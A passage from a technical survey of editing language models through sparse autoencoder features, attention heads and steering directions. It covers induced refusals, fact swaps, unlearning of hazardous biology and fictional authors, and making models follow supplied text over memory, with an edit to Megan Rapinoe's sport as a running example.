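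An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find. Researchers label its features afterwards by reading the passages on which each is most active, often with help from another language model. Anthropic found features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet for San Francisco and for the scientist Rosalind Franklin. These features responded to pictures as well as to names and descriptions in many languages. A feature for Rapinoe that worked this way would also respond to "the author of *One Life*", which an edit tied to her name misses. Features can also be more abstract, such as those that affect whether a model answers from memory or from a text in the prompt.

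To edit a feature, the experimenter chooses a new activation c and adds the difference to the hidden state:

h → h + (c − aⱼ)dⱼ

Researchers can clamp a feature by setting its activation to a chosen value. Suppose a "soccer" feature has a direction dⱼ of length 1 and an activation of 4. Clamping the activation to 0 moves the state by 4, and clamping it to −20 moves the state by 24. Researchers can also add a fixed multiple of dⱼ regardless of the current activation, which is ordinary activation steering with a vector from the dictionary.

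Some software replaces h with an edited copy of ĥ instead, which discards everything the SAE failed to capture. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, measured this loss for four public SAEs. They replaced h with ĥ at layer 1 without editing any feature, then asked the model for the countries and continents of cities it knew. The model still gave 95 percent of the right answers with the best SAE, but at most 1 percent with the worst.

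### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted Gemma 2 for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

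Next, they recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for unknown names is

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by the share of unknown names it was active on minus the share of known names. A feature active on 90 percent of unknown players and 5 percent of known ones would score 0.85. They computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score among the four was highest. They reversed the subtraction to find a feature for known names. The best features were in the middle layers, starting around layer 9 in the two-billion-parameter model. The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-name feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

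These features are imperfect detectors. On 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active for 53 percent of titles in Gemma 2 2B and 76 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-name feature was active for 6 percent and 13 percent, respectively. Some titles may match older songs, but an editor who used the unknown-name feature to decide when to apply an edit would probably miss many unknown names.

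The steering experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on the base model. Ferrando and colleagues asked 100 questions about unknown names, some of which the model already refused to answer. They added the unknown-name direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The model then refused almost every time, for all four kinds of name. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. The unedited model refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they added the known-name direction.

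Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Both directions generally had weaker effects in Llama and Gemma 2 9B. The near-total refusal also occurred on questions about unknown names, which are easier to make a model refuse than questions about Rapinoe would be.

### How hard the edit pushes

The refusals required a strength of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the hidden state at those layers. If the added vector is at right angles to the state, adding it at this strength turns the state by about 63 degrees, so the later layers receive mostly the added vector. Any vector this long might disrupt the model enough to stop it answering.

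A second experiment partly answers this objection. Ferrando and colleagues changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. Because this edit only removes a signal, it is better evidence that refusals in the unedited model depend on that direction.

In their examples, the output also changes with the strength of the edit. The unedited model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. At a strength of 200, it generated a reply that it had no access to real-time information. At 500, within the range used for the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player, although everyone in the players' dataset played basketball. From 800, it changed his surname to Barnhart, and at 1,200 the reply began with a fragment of a word. A privacy edit based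 on this feature could therefore still produce false statements about someone, and its strength would need testing on complete answers.

### Why the model stops answering

The unknown-name feature seems to work by interfering with recall. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "NBA" and "Clippers". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction at a known name, the heads attended less to that name. Adding the known-name direction had the opposite effect. The facts may still be present in the name's hidden state, but less of them reaches the answer.

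To check this, they compared the chosen features with ten random ones. The unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered attention significantly more than only one, although the second-best feature did so for nine. These tests used a strength of 100 in Gemma, and the model still gave Barnhorst a birthplace at that strength. Reduced attention may therefore be only part of the reason for the refusals, especially since the steering also changed tokens after the name.

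For Rapinoe, the edit would add the unknown-name direction whenever her name appears. It needs no forget set, which is an advantage with someone so famous. But it would suppress harmless answers along with private ones, because the feature represents whether the model recognises a name, not which facts are sensitive.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that helps predict mistakes. When one right answer is compared with one wrong one, the feature's activation just before each answer identifies the wrong one about 73 percent of the time. Such a feature could be used to detect when a suppressed model is about to invent something, though they tested it only on unedited models.

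### Refusal as the default in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features (30 million in this case) to reproduce what the MLP blocks compute. They traced which features influenced one another on a given prompt, then changed some of them in the real model to check the traced influences.

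When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Without the chat format, and given only the start of a sentence, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate this group further. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, allowing Claude to answer "Basketball".

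Editing these features had the expected effects in most cases. Strengthening the "known answer" features for Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, whereas Gemma did refuse when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened a similar feature. This may be because Claude's "known answer" features stayed active and kept inhibiting refusal. The two experiments also used different models, tokens and strengths. Lindsey and colleagues say the edits had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, which suggests that they found only part of the mechanism.

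A model can recognise a name without having the facts to answer a question about it, and then answer anyway. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, Claude refused. This may also explain some of the facts that models invent after a suppression edit, as when a Llama model said that a fictional author's father was a chef. If an edit suppresses the facts but leaves the recognition features active, nothing triggers a refusal. Turani and colleagues didn't examine recognition features, so this is a guess, but an editor could test it by combining GUARD-IT with the unknown-name direction.

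### Swapping Texas for California

Feature edits can also replace one fact with another. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The model also uses a shortcut that links Dallas to Austin more directly.

They then recorded which features represented California when the prompt named Oakland. In the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, but some swaps needed a stronger intervention.

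The two-step question about Rapinoe tests this behaviour. Replacing "soccer" features with "tennis" features before the model looks up the governing body should make it answer "International Tennis Federation". Unlike SAKE, this edit should not require training on that answer.

However, the swap changes the Texas features on one prompt, whatever activated them, and doesn't edit the fact that Dallas is in Texas. If the swap stayed in place for other prompts, a question about the capital of Texas would probably also get "Sacramento". The researchers also chose examples that worked. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they don't report a success rate for swaps over a large set of facts.

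### The first attempts to remove knowledge

In 2024, Farrell and colleagues tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology by editing SAE features. They tested the models on the 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the biology part of WMDP. Gemma 2B answered 44 percent of the questions correctly, but guessing alone would give about 25 percent, so they kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options.

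The first test changed one feature, which is active on text about natural selection, mutations and adaptation. The change applied only to tokens where the feature was already active. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model remained more than 99 percent confident in the right answer when the feature was set to 0, but became more than 99 percent confident in a wrong answer when it was set to about −20. Performance on unrelated questions stayed the same down to −30.

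Setting the features to zero failed, which suggests that the rest of the hidden state still contained enough information for the model to answer. Setting them to a large negative value adds something new that pushes the model away from the answer, so it resembles steering more than deletion.

Removing a broader range of knowledge took 10 to 20 features. Farrell and colleagues discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text and ranked the others by how often they were active on hazardous biology. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared these SAE edits with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains the weights to push hidden states on hazardous text in a random direction while keeping other states in place. The two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE edits hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but raised prediction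 error on ordinary web text less.

They also kept the original features as gates but replaced their directions with random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the random directions removed much less knowledge than the original ones and did more harm to ordinary text. In the older Gemma 2B, they worked as well as the original ones, which is consistent with Nullify passing with a random direction.

### Making the removal permanent

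Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use SAE features to decide what to change and then train the change into the weights. They select features that are active more often, and much more strongly, on hazardous text than on related harmless text. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, to minimise three terms:

- the activation of the selected features on hazardous text
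- the change in hidden states on harmless text
- the change in final-layer states on a small set of sentences about the topic, which should keep the writing fluent

The table shows their results on hazardous biology. ELM also changes the weights, training the model to treat the hazardous topic like a harmless one. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the fluency of responses to prompts about the topic, including harmless ones, from 0 to 2.

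| Model and method | Hazardous questions (%) | Other biology questions (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
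| CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to near chance and lost at most 2.7 points on other biology questions. The comparison with older methods looks fair, since Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and used separate questions to choose among them. CRISP reduced Llama's fluency by more than a third, but the older methods did worse. After RMU, for example, Llama continued a harmless sentence about viral replication with strings of "is being in is", while the CRISP version went on to discuss viral proteins.

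The paper's separate columns for forgetting, other knowledge and text quality are a better guide than its overall score, which combines them in a harmonic mean. The overall score is a poor way to rank unlearning methods because it can favour an unedited model. For biology, the unedited Llama scores 56.6, above RMU's 52.5. For cybersecurity, CRISP scores only 0.4 points more than the unedited Llama and 3.6 points less than the unedited Gemma.

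When the change is trained into the weights, deleting a hook won't restore the knowledge. Someone with access to the model could still try to recover it by other means. Ashuach and colleagues leave resistance to such attacks for future work.

### Forgetting one author

Two studies from 2026 used TOFU's fictional authors to test whether SAEs are selective enough to make a model forget one person. This is a much narrower target than hazardous biology, which is a broad topic with its own vocabulary.

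Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, varied the number of features in the dictionary from about 4,000 to 64,000. They trained SAEs at every layer of four small models. For each author, they ranked features by how much more active they were on that author than on the others, took the top 50 to 500, and turned them down. The highest-ranked feature kept about 2 percent of its activation and the lowest-ranked kept all of it. Their measure of success is

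selectivity = (increase in loss on the forgotten author) / (increase in loss on the other authors)

The table also gives the overlap between the features active on the forgotten author and those active on the others, where 1 means the two sets are identical.

| Model | Selectivity, 4,000 features | Selectivity, 64,000 features | Overlap, 4,000 features | Overlap, 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
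| GPT-2 Small | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.6 | 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Larger dictionaries made the edit more selective in the larger models. Hatua and colleagues suggest this is because the forgotten author then shares fewer features with the others. However, selectivity was only loosely linked to feature overlap. It rose fivefold in GPT-2 Large, where overlap fell slightly, but only doubled in Llama, where overlap fell much more. More accurate reconstruction could also explain the improvement. The edit replaces the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors raise the loss on every author. If a larger dictionary reduces these errors, selectivity improves even if the features are no more specific. Comparing the edited model with one that uses the unedited reconstruction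 would separate the two effects.

Selectivity also doesn't show how much the model forgot. A loss increase of 0.6 on one author and 0.1 on the rest gives a ratio of 6, and so do increases of 0.006 and 0.001. The study doesn't measure fluency, and it found no consistent pattern in which layers worked best.

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary SAE training is badly suited to narrow targets. Suppose that a hidden state is a sum of separate concepts. If Eⱼ is the average squared length of concept j's contribution and Cⱼ is the share of it that the SAE captures, then, under simplifying assumptions, the copying error is

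Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

An SAE reduces this error most by capturing concepts with large E. In one layer of a small Qwen model, E was about 329 times larger for the three strongest directions in background text than for the three strongest that remained in text about the forgotten authors after the background directions were removed. Capturing one more percent of the background would therefore reduce the error about three times as much as capturing everything specific to those authors.

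SCALPEL changes how the SAE is trained. It rewrites the questions and answers about each author in many forms, including biographies and translations into other languages and back, while keeping names and dates fixed. An extra term in the training objective rewards the SAE for giving similar features to different texts about the same author, and dissimilar features to texts about other people or from Wikipedia. The SAE's dictionary has two parts, one for what the texts share and one for what is specific to an author, and the edit subtracts only features from the second part.

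The five most selective features for an author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on background text in an ordinary SAE. The extra training term raised this to 4.0, and the full method to 24.5. Zehavi and colleagues prove a bound that shows why the ratio matters. If every chosen feature has a ratio of at least s, the average change to background states is at most

(α / s) × (the features' total average activity on the author)

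With the strength α and the activity on the author held fixed, raising s from 2 to 20 makes the bound ten times smaller. The bound limits only the average change, so the answer to a particular question about someone else could still change more.

In tests of forgetting 20 authors, SCALPEL kept much more of the model's utility than an ordinary SAE at the same level of forgetting, in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to about two billion parameters. It was competitive with, but not clearly better than, RMU and Gradient Difference, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set. SCALPEL's main advantages are that it doesn't change the weights and it shows which features it changes. The metrics cover utility and answer quality but include no separate score for fluency.

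### Why one feature is rarely one fact

An editor who wants to change only Rapinoe's sport would ideally find a feature that means "Megan Rapinoe plays soccer". An SAE is unlikely to learn one, because possible pairs of person and fact far outnumber the features in any dictionary, and each pair appears in very little text. The SAE can represent the state at her name more efficiently by combining a feature for Rapinoe, or for women athletes, with a feature for soccer. It can then reuse the soccer feature for Alex Morgan and the Rapinoe feature for Rapinoe's birthplace.

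Chaudhary and Geiger found that early SAEs separated related facts poorly. They swapped features between 40 cities in GPT-2 small, trying to change a city's country while keeping its continent. At layer 1, the best SAE changed the country in 95 percent of cases but preserved the continent in only 51 percent, little better than swapping individual neurons. DAS scored 94 and 93 percent respectively, which shows that the model represented the two facts in separable directions that the SAEs failed to find.

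Those were SAEs for a very small model, and designs have improved. *SAEBench* compared seven kinds and found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once, were best at separating attributes. They also had the least feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95 percent of them and inactive on the rest, because other features already include that information.

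Absorption would be a serious problem for the Rapinoe edit. If the dictionary has a feature for her, its direction may already include soccer, and the general soccer feature may then be inactive at her name. In that case, turning down the general feature would change nothing for her but would still affect less famous players. An editor should check which features are active on the actual prompts before relying on a label.

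Labels can also leave out some of what a feature responds to. CRISP selected two Gemma features that a public database labelled as being about flowers and financial crises, but the first was also active on text about viral replication and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing them was reasonable for the task but could also affect what the model writes about flowers or banks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that a new labelling method made SAE steering perform as well as a LoRA baseline, which suggests that better labels help.

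Knowledge about one person is also spread over many features. Hatua and colleagues turned down at least 50 features for each author, although TOFU has only 20 questions about each. *SAEBench* notes that steering a few important features can change a model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many. But to remove the concept's influence by setting features to zero, an editor has to find all of them.

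The breadth of features is partly an advantage when replacing Rapinoe's sport, because lowering the soccer features and raising the tennis ones should also change her team and league. Her birthplace might stay the same if it has separate features. A hook could apply the edit only at her name, so no feature would have to represent the whole fact that Rapinoe plays soccer.

That division works only for attributes that many people share. The details people are most likely to want removed, such as a home address or a false accusation, often belong to one person and appear in few texts. Zehavi and colleagues' argument implies that an ordinary SAE gains almost nothing by learning a feature for such details. Training a special SAE on them might help, but someone would first have to collect the information the person wanted deleted and write it out in many forms.

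## Making a model follow the supplied text over its memory

When a user pastes in a story in which Megan Rapinoe is a tennis player, the new fact is already in the prompt. An edit only has to make the model answer from the story, not write "tennis" into a hidden state, so the same edit could work for stories about other people. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a contradiction between the prompt and what the model has stored. REMEDI helped GPT-J use biographies it would otherwise have ignored, but REMEDI had to compute a new vector from each biography. The methods below are attempts to find a general way to switch a model between relying on the text and relying on its memory.

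Most of the studies covered here use two test sets, NQ-Swap and MacNoise. Each item has a question and a passage in which the dataset's makers have replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The model succeeds if it gives the passage's answer.

### Scaling one attention head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory about capital cities. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model answered from the prompt 26 percent of the time and from memory 43 percent of the time.

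To find the attention heads responsible, Yu and colleagues measured how much each head's output raised the score of the prompt's answer, "London", compared with the stored answer, "Warsaw". Heads that consistently raise the score of the prompt's answer more are called context heads, and those that raise the stored answer's score more are called memory heads. Yu and colleagues then chose one head and multiplied the vectors it copies by a constant tuned on 200 prompts.

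The best edit multiplied a memory head in layer 15 by −0.7. Across all 62,992 prompts, answers from the text rose to 86 percent and answers from memory fell to 4 percent. Because the factor is negative, the head suppresses the answer it previously promoted. Strengthening a context head instead added only 12 points.

The edit didn't carry over to the wider range of facts in CounterFact. With the same heads and constants, the model gave fewer answers from either the supplied text or its memory, and more invalid ones. The memory head mostly promotes geographical words, so an editor would probably need a different head for a fact like Rapinoe's sport.

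### Heads that switch roles

An attention head's role can depend on how the prompt presents the conflict, even for one kind of fact. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual heads in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows how this changed the probability of the text's answer about a capital when the text was one false sentence and when it was a coherent paragraph of false evidence.

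| Head (layer, number) | One false sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Switching off either of the last two heads would make the model more likely to follow a one-line correction but less likely to follow a full article.

Edits to several heads can also partly cancel out. In a test that pushed Gemma towards its stored answer, switching off the best head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though switching off any one of them alone raised it. Li and colleagues suggest that changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

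Their method, JuICE (Just Run Twice), deals with both problems:

1. It scales each head up and down on four example prompts that cover different kinds of conflict.
2. It discards any head that hurts in one of those kinds, and keeps a handful of the most helpful, for example five.
3. The model reads the user's prompt without any edit, and JuICE saves the outputs of the chosen heads.
4. The model reads the prompt again. JuICE adds a multiple of each saved output to the same head's new output.

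The saved outputs come from an unedited run, so a change to one head can't distort the correction for the next. This requires a second pass through the model.

The table compares JuICE with a plain instruction. Each cell gives accuracy for the unedited model, the instruction and JuICE, in that order.

| Model | NQ-Swap | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 38.7 / 40.9 / 58.4 | 45.0 / 47.4 / 66.2 |
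| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 / 39.6 / 49.5 | 34.9 / 39.5 / 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.5 / 33.4 / 35.3 | 43.4 / 46.9 / 66.8 |

On NQ-Swap, the instruction improved Llama 3's accuracy nearly as much as JuICE did. JuICE's largest gain in that model was on a task that requires an unexpected ending to a familiar proverb. It raised accuracy there from 24.5 to 75.4 percent, while the instruction didn't help. These were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions as chat models are, so the instruction might work better in a chat model.

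### SpARE

SpARE, which Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, edits sparse autoencoder features instead of heads. Zhao and colleagues first trained simple classifiers on the model's hidden states to distinguish passages that contradict its memory from passages that agree with it. Both the classifiers and SpARE's edits worked best in the middle layers.

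Such a classifier could be used to apply SpARE only when it detects a conflict, but SpARE's main tests contained only conflicts, so they don't show how well the two would work together. The classifier also detects only that the supplied text and the model's memory disagree, so someone still has to decide which one the model should trust.

To make a model follow the text, SpARE takes four steps:

1. The model answers questions about conflicting passages. SpARE sorts the prompts by whether the answer came from the text or from memory, and saves the hidden state at the last token of each.
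2. It converts the states into SAE features and computes the mutual information between each feature and the source of the answer. This measures how much the feature's activation reveals about which source the model will use. SpARE keeps the highest-scoring features.
3. It divides these into text features, which are more active when the model follows the passage, and memory features. For each feature it records the average activation, t for a text feature and m for a memory feature.
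4. On a new prompt, it compares the current activation a with that average. It removes min(a, m) of each memory feature and adds max(t − a, 0) of each text feature.

The edit to the last token's state is then

h → h + α(sum of added features − sum of removed features)

Suppose a memory feature has an average activation of 2. If its current activation is 3, SpARE removes 2, and if it is 1, SpARE removes 1. If a text feature has an average of 4 and a current activation of 1, SpARE adds 3, but it adds nothing if the activation is already 5. The size of the edit therefore depends on how active each feature already is. Applying the same correction to every prompt instead gave results close to the unedited model's. Removing memory features without adding text features was even worse, and the model gave neither the answer from memory nor the one from the text.

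Zhao and colleagues compared SpARE with putting worked examples in the prompt, where each example's answer comes from a passage that conflicts with the model's memory. The cells give the percentage of answers that matched the text for the unedited model, the model with worked examples, and the model with SpARE.

| Model | NQ-Swap | MacNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43 / 73 / 78 | 69 / 52 / 92 |
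| Llama 2 7B | 42 / 63 / 69 | 62 / 48 / 87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 / 70 / 74 | 59 / 47 / 88 |

On NQ-Swap, the examples came within about 4 to 6 points of SpARE. But on MacNoise, they made the models less likely to follow the text, so examples aren't a dependable substitute for SpARE.

SpARE may change more features than it needs to. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, changing one well-chosen feature sometimes worked better than changing all the text features SpARE had selected. They looked for features that many other features activate, and kept only eight for the whole model. Across three models, this approach improved accuracy by an average of 18 percent over the best method that edits many features. Weak edits seem to reduce the effect of strong ones, as with JuICE's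 heads.

### One direction for every conflict

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) presents evidence that a one-dimensional subspace may help determine whether many models use context or prior knowledge. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used this idea to build a simpler edit. They average the last token's hidden states over questions without a passage, then subtract the average over the same questions with a conflicting passage. The result is a direction that points towards memory, and subtracting a multiple of it at one layer pushes the model towards the passage.

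They also tested the older methods on newer, instruction-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of NQ-Swap responses that contained the text's answer and not the stored one.

| Model | Unedited | SpARE | JuICE | Single direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.7 | 54.4 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.6 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 60.2 |

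SpARE gained 35 points on Llama 3 in Zhao and colleagues' test but only 3 on Llama 3.1 in Lou and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models, prompts and scoring, and Lou and colleagues were testing SpARE as a competitor to their own method. Even so, the single direction's gains of 6 to 19 points are probably a more realistic guide to newer models than the 28 to 35 points that SpARE first achieved on the same dataset.

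The direction also helped on other tasks, though unevenly. Llama 3.1's score rose from 62 to 82 percent on a benchmark of deliberately false documents, but only from 23.7 to 25.8 percent on one with ordinary retrieved documents, which can be long, outdated or only partly relevant. On questions with no conflicting passage, which the unedited model always answered correctly, the edit reduced accuracy to between 86 and 92 percent, so an editor would want a gate here as well.

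Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, give reasons to doubt that one direction controls every conflict. They told models that grass is purple, either as a definite fact or as an unverified rumour, and found directions that track how authoritative the claim sounds. Swapping the values along these directions between the two versions reproduced 68 percent of the wording's effect in Qwen2.5 7B. But on questions about what objects are made of, directions learned from colours reproduced only 9 percent of the effect, compared with 57 percent for directions learned from materials.

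The two papers may not disagree. Lou and colleagues add a vector at a tuned strength, and a strong enough vector can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Shih and colleagues swap only values that occur naturally. They also found that a direction learned from one kind of geographical fact could reveal almost perfectly how authoritative a claim about another kind was, but changing it at a single layer hardly affected which source the model used. An accurate conflict detector may therefore be a poor guide to where to edit.

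### Capitals, famous names and larger models

Well-known facts can be very hard to override. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a false capital, then asked for the capital. The model kept its stored answer 99 percent of the time. When they named the wrong winner of an Olympic event, it kept the stored answer 9 percent of the time and followed the prompt 77 percent of the time. They then tried to steer the remaining answers towards the prompt, and succeeded in 1 percent of cases for capitals and 24 percent for Olympic winners.

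Their edit added a vector at one layer without tuning its strength, so the result doesn't show that a stronger edit would fail. The 99 percent figure also depends on the prompt's wording. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B gave the true capital only 17 percent of the time after a false sentence. Their prompt repeated that sentence and stopped just before the city's name, which encourages copying. Bae and colleagues asked a question instead.

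In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on 31 models and found the same sensitivity. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the form of the question shifted the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Results from a single prompt format are therefore weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a fact.

The experiments confirmed that larger models tend to answer from memory more often. For athletes' sports, the correlation with model size was 0.80. Part of the reason is that small models often have no stored answer to give. None of the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could name the author of any book in the test. Averaged over all 31 models, the models gave the stored sport in 22 percent of prompts about athletes and the stored language in 58 percent of prompts about countries' official languages. Rapinoe's sport may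 therefore be easier to override than some other facts, although her fame makes it harder.

A country's fame has a less consistent effect. Yu and colleagues had found that models rely more on memory for countries that appear often in their training data. Fouilhé and colleagues saw this pattern clearly in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models were trained on far more text and may have firmly memorized facts about even obscure countries. Fouilhé and colleagues also had to use general word frequencies to estimate how often each country appears in the training data, and these estimates may be inaccurate for Qwen.

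Training a model to be an assistant doesn't reliably make it follow the supplied text over its memory either. This training reduced reliance on memory by an average of 13 points in Qwen3 models but increased it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

### How often current models ignore the text

Commercial models still have this problem on some tasks. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to set aside their own beliefs and answer multiple-choice questions from a passage alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted the model's beliefs with an implausible claim than when it agreed with them. One such passage attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. When the task was only to copy the relevant sentence, the conflict made little difference.

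Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports much better results for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When given one false sentence and told to answer "based ONLY" on it, all five followed it about 100 percent of the time. But this test was easier, because the false answers were ordinary names, such as another film director, and the models often had no correct answer in memory. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62 percent of the full set of questions correctly and Claude 52 percent. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, kept only beliefs that a model held consistently across several wordings.

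Jeripity Venkata also tested models that had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. With no instruction about which source to use, Claude accepted a contradicting sentence 95 percent of the time for the least-known subjects and 72 percent for the best-known. GPT-5.5's figures were almost the same. A model may therefore be less likely to follow the story if the user asks about Rapinoe's sport before pasting it in. The study didn't test whether the "based ONLY" instruction would fix this.

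The two studies suggest that current models follow a plausible text when told to, but are less reliable when the text is strange and the question requires more than copying from it. Questions about fiction often meet both conditions. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2, so this difference in reliability may have changed. Customers of closed models can change only the prompt.

### When better wording is enough

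Changing the prompt is often the better first step. In Shih and colleagues' colour test, Qwen2.5 7B followed the text 14 percent of the time when the text presented the claim as a rumour and 90 percent when the text presented it as definite. Steering the model on the rumour prompts raised the 14 percent to 76 percent, so rewriting the sentence worked better than steering. Not every rewording helps, however, as changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made a difference of about one point.

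A model is also more likely to follow a fuller passage. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph of about 120 tokens, all 31 models became more likely to give the text's answer, by a median of 19 points. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage helped on tasks that depend on the text, sometimes more than adding a carefully written explanation. In Lou and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1, strengthening the evidence in the prompt from level 1 to level 8 on their scale raised text-following from 49 to 74 percent without an edit. Steering raised it to only 56 percent at level 1 and added one point at level 8.

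For the Rapinoe story, a user could therefore state near the start that she is a tennis player, repeat it, and ask for answers based only on the story. Editing the model's representations is more useful to someone who runs an open model and can't rewrite the text, for example because it comes from a search engine. It might also help where instructions fail, as they did on the proverbs.

Making a model follow the supplied text more closely is risky when the text comes from an untrusted source. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, a plausible false passage still reduced its accuracy from 89 to 34 percent. An edit that makes the model favour the text would presumably make this worse, so operators should use it only with sources they trust.

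Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring what an edit adds to a prompt. They tested only questions on which the model had ignored the passage when given an ordinary prompt. On NQ-Swap, worked examples corrected 14 to 23 percent of these failures, and the edit, SpARE, corrected 49 to 70 percent. A better prompt might also have corrected some of them, so a fairer comparison would first try a firm instruction and a repeated passage, then apply the edit to the questions the model still gets wrong.

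## Checking the whole answer for failures and side effects

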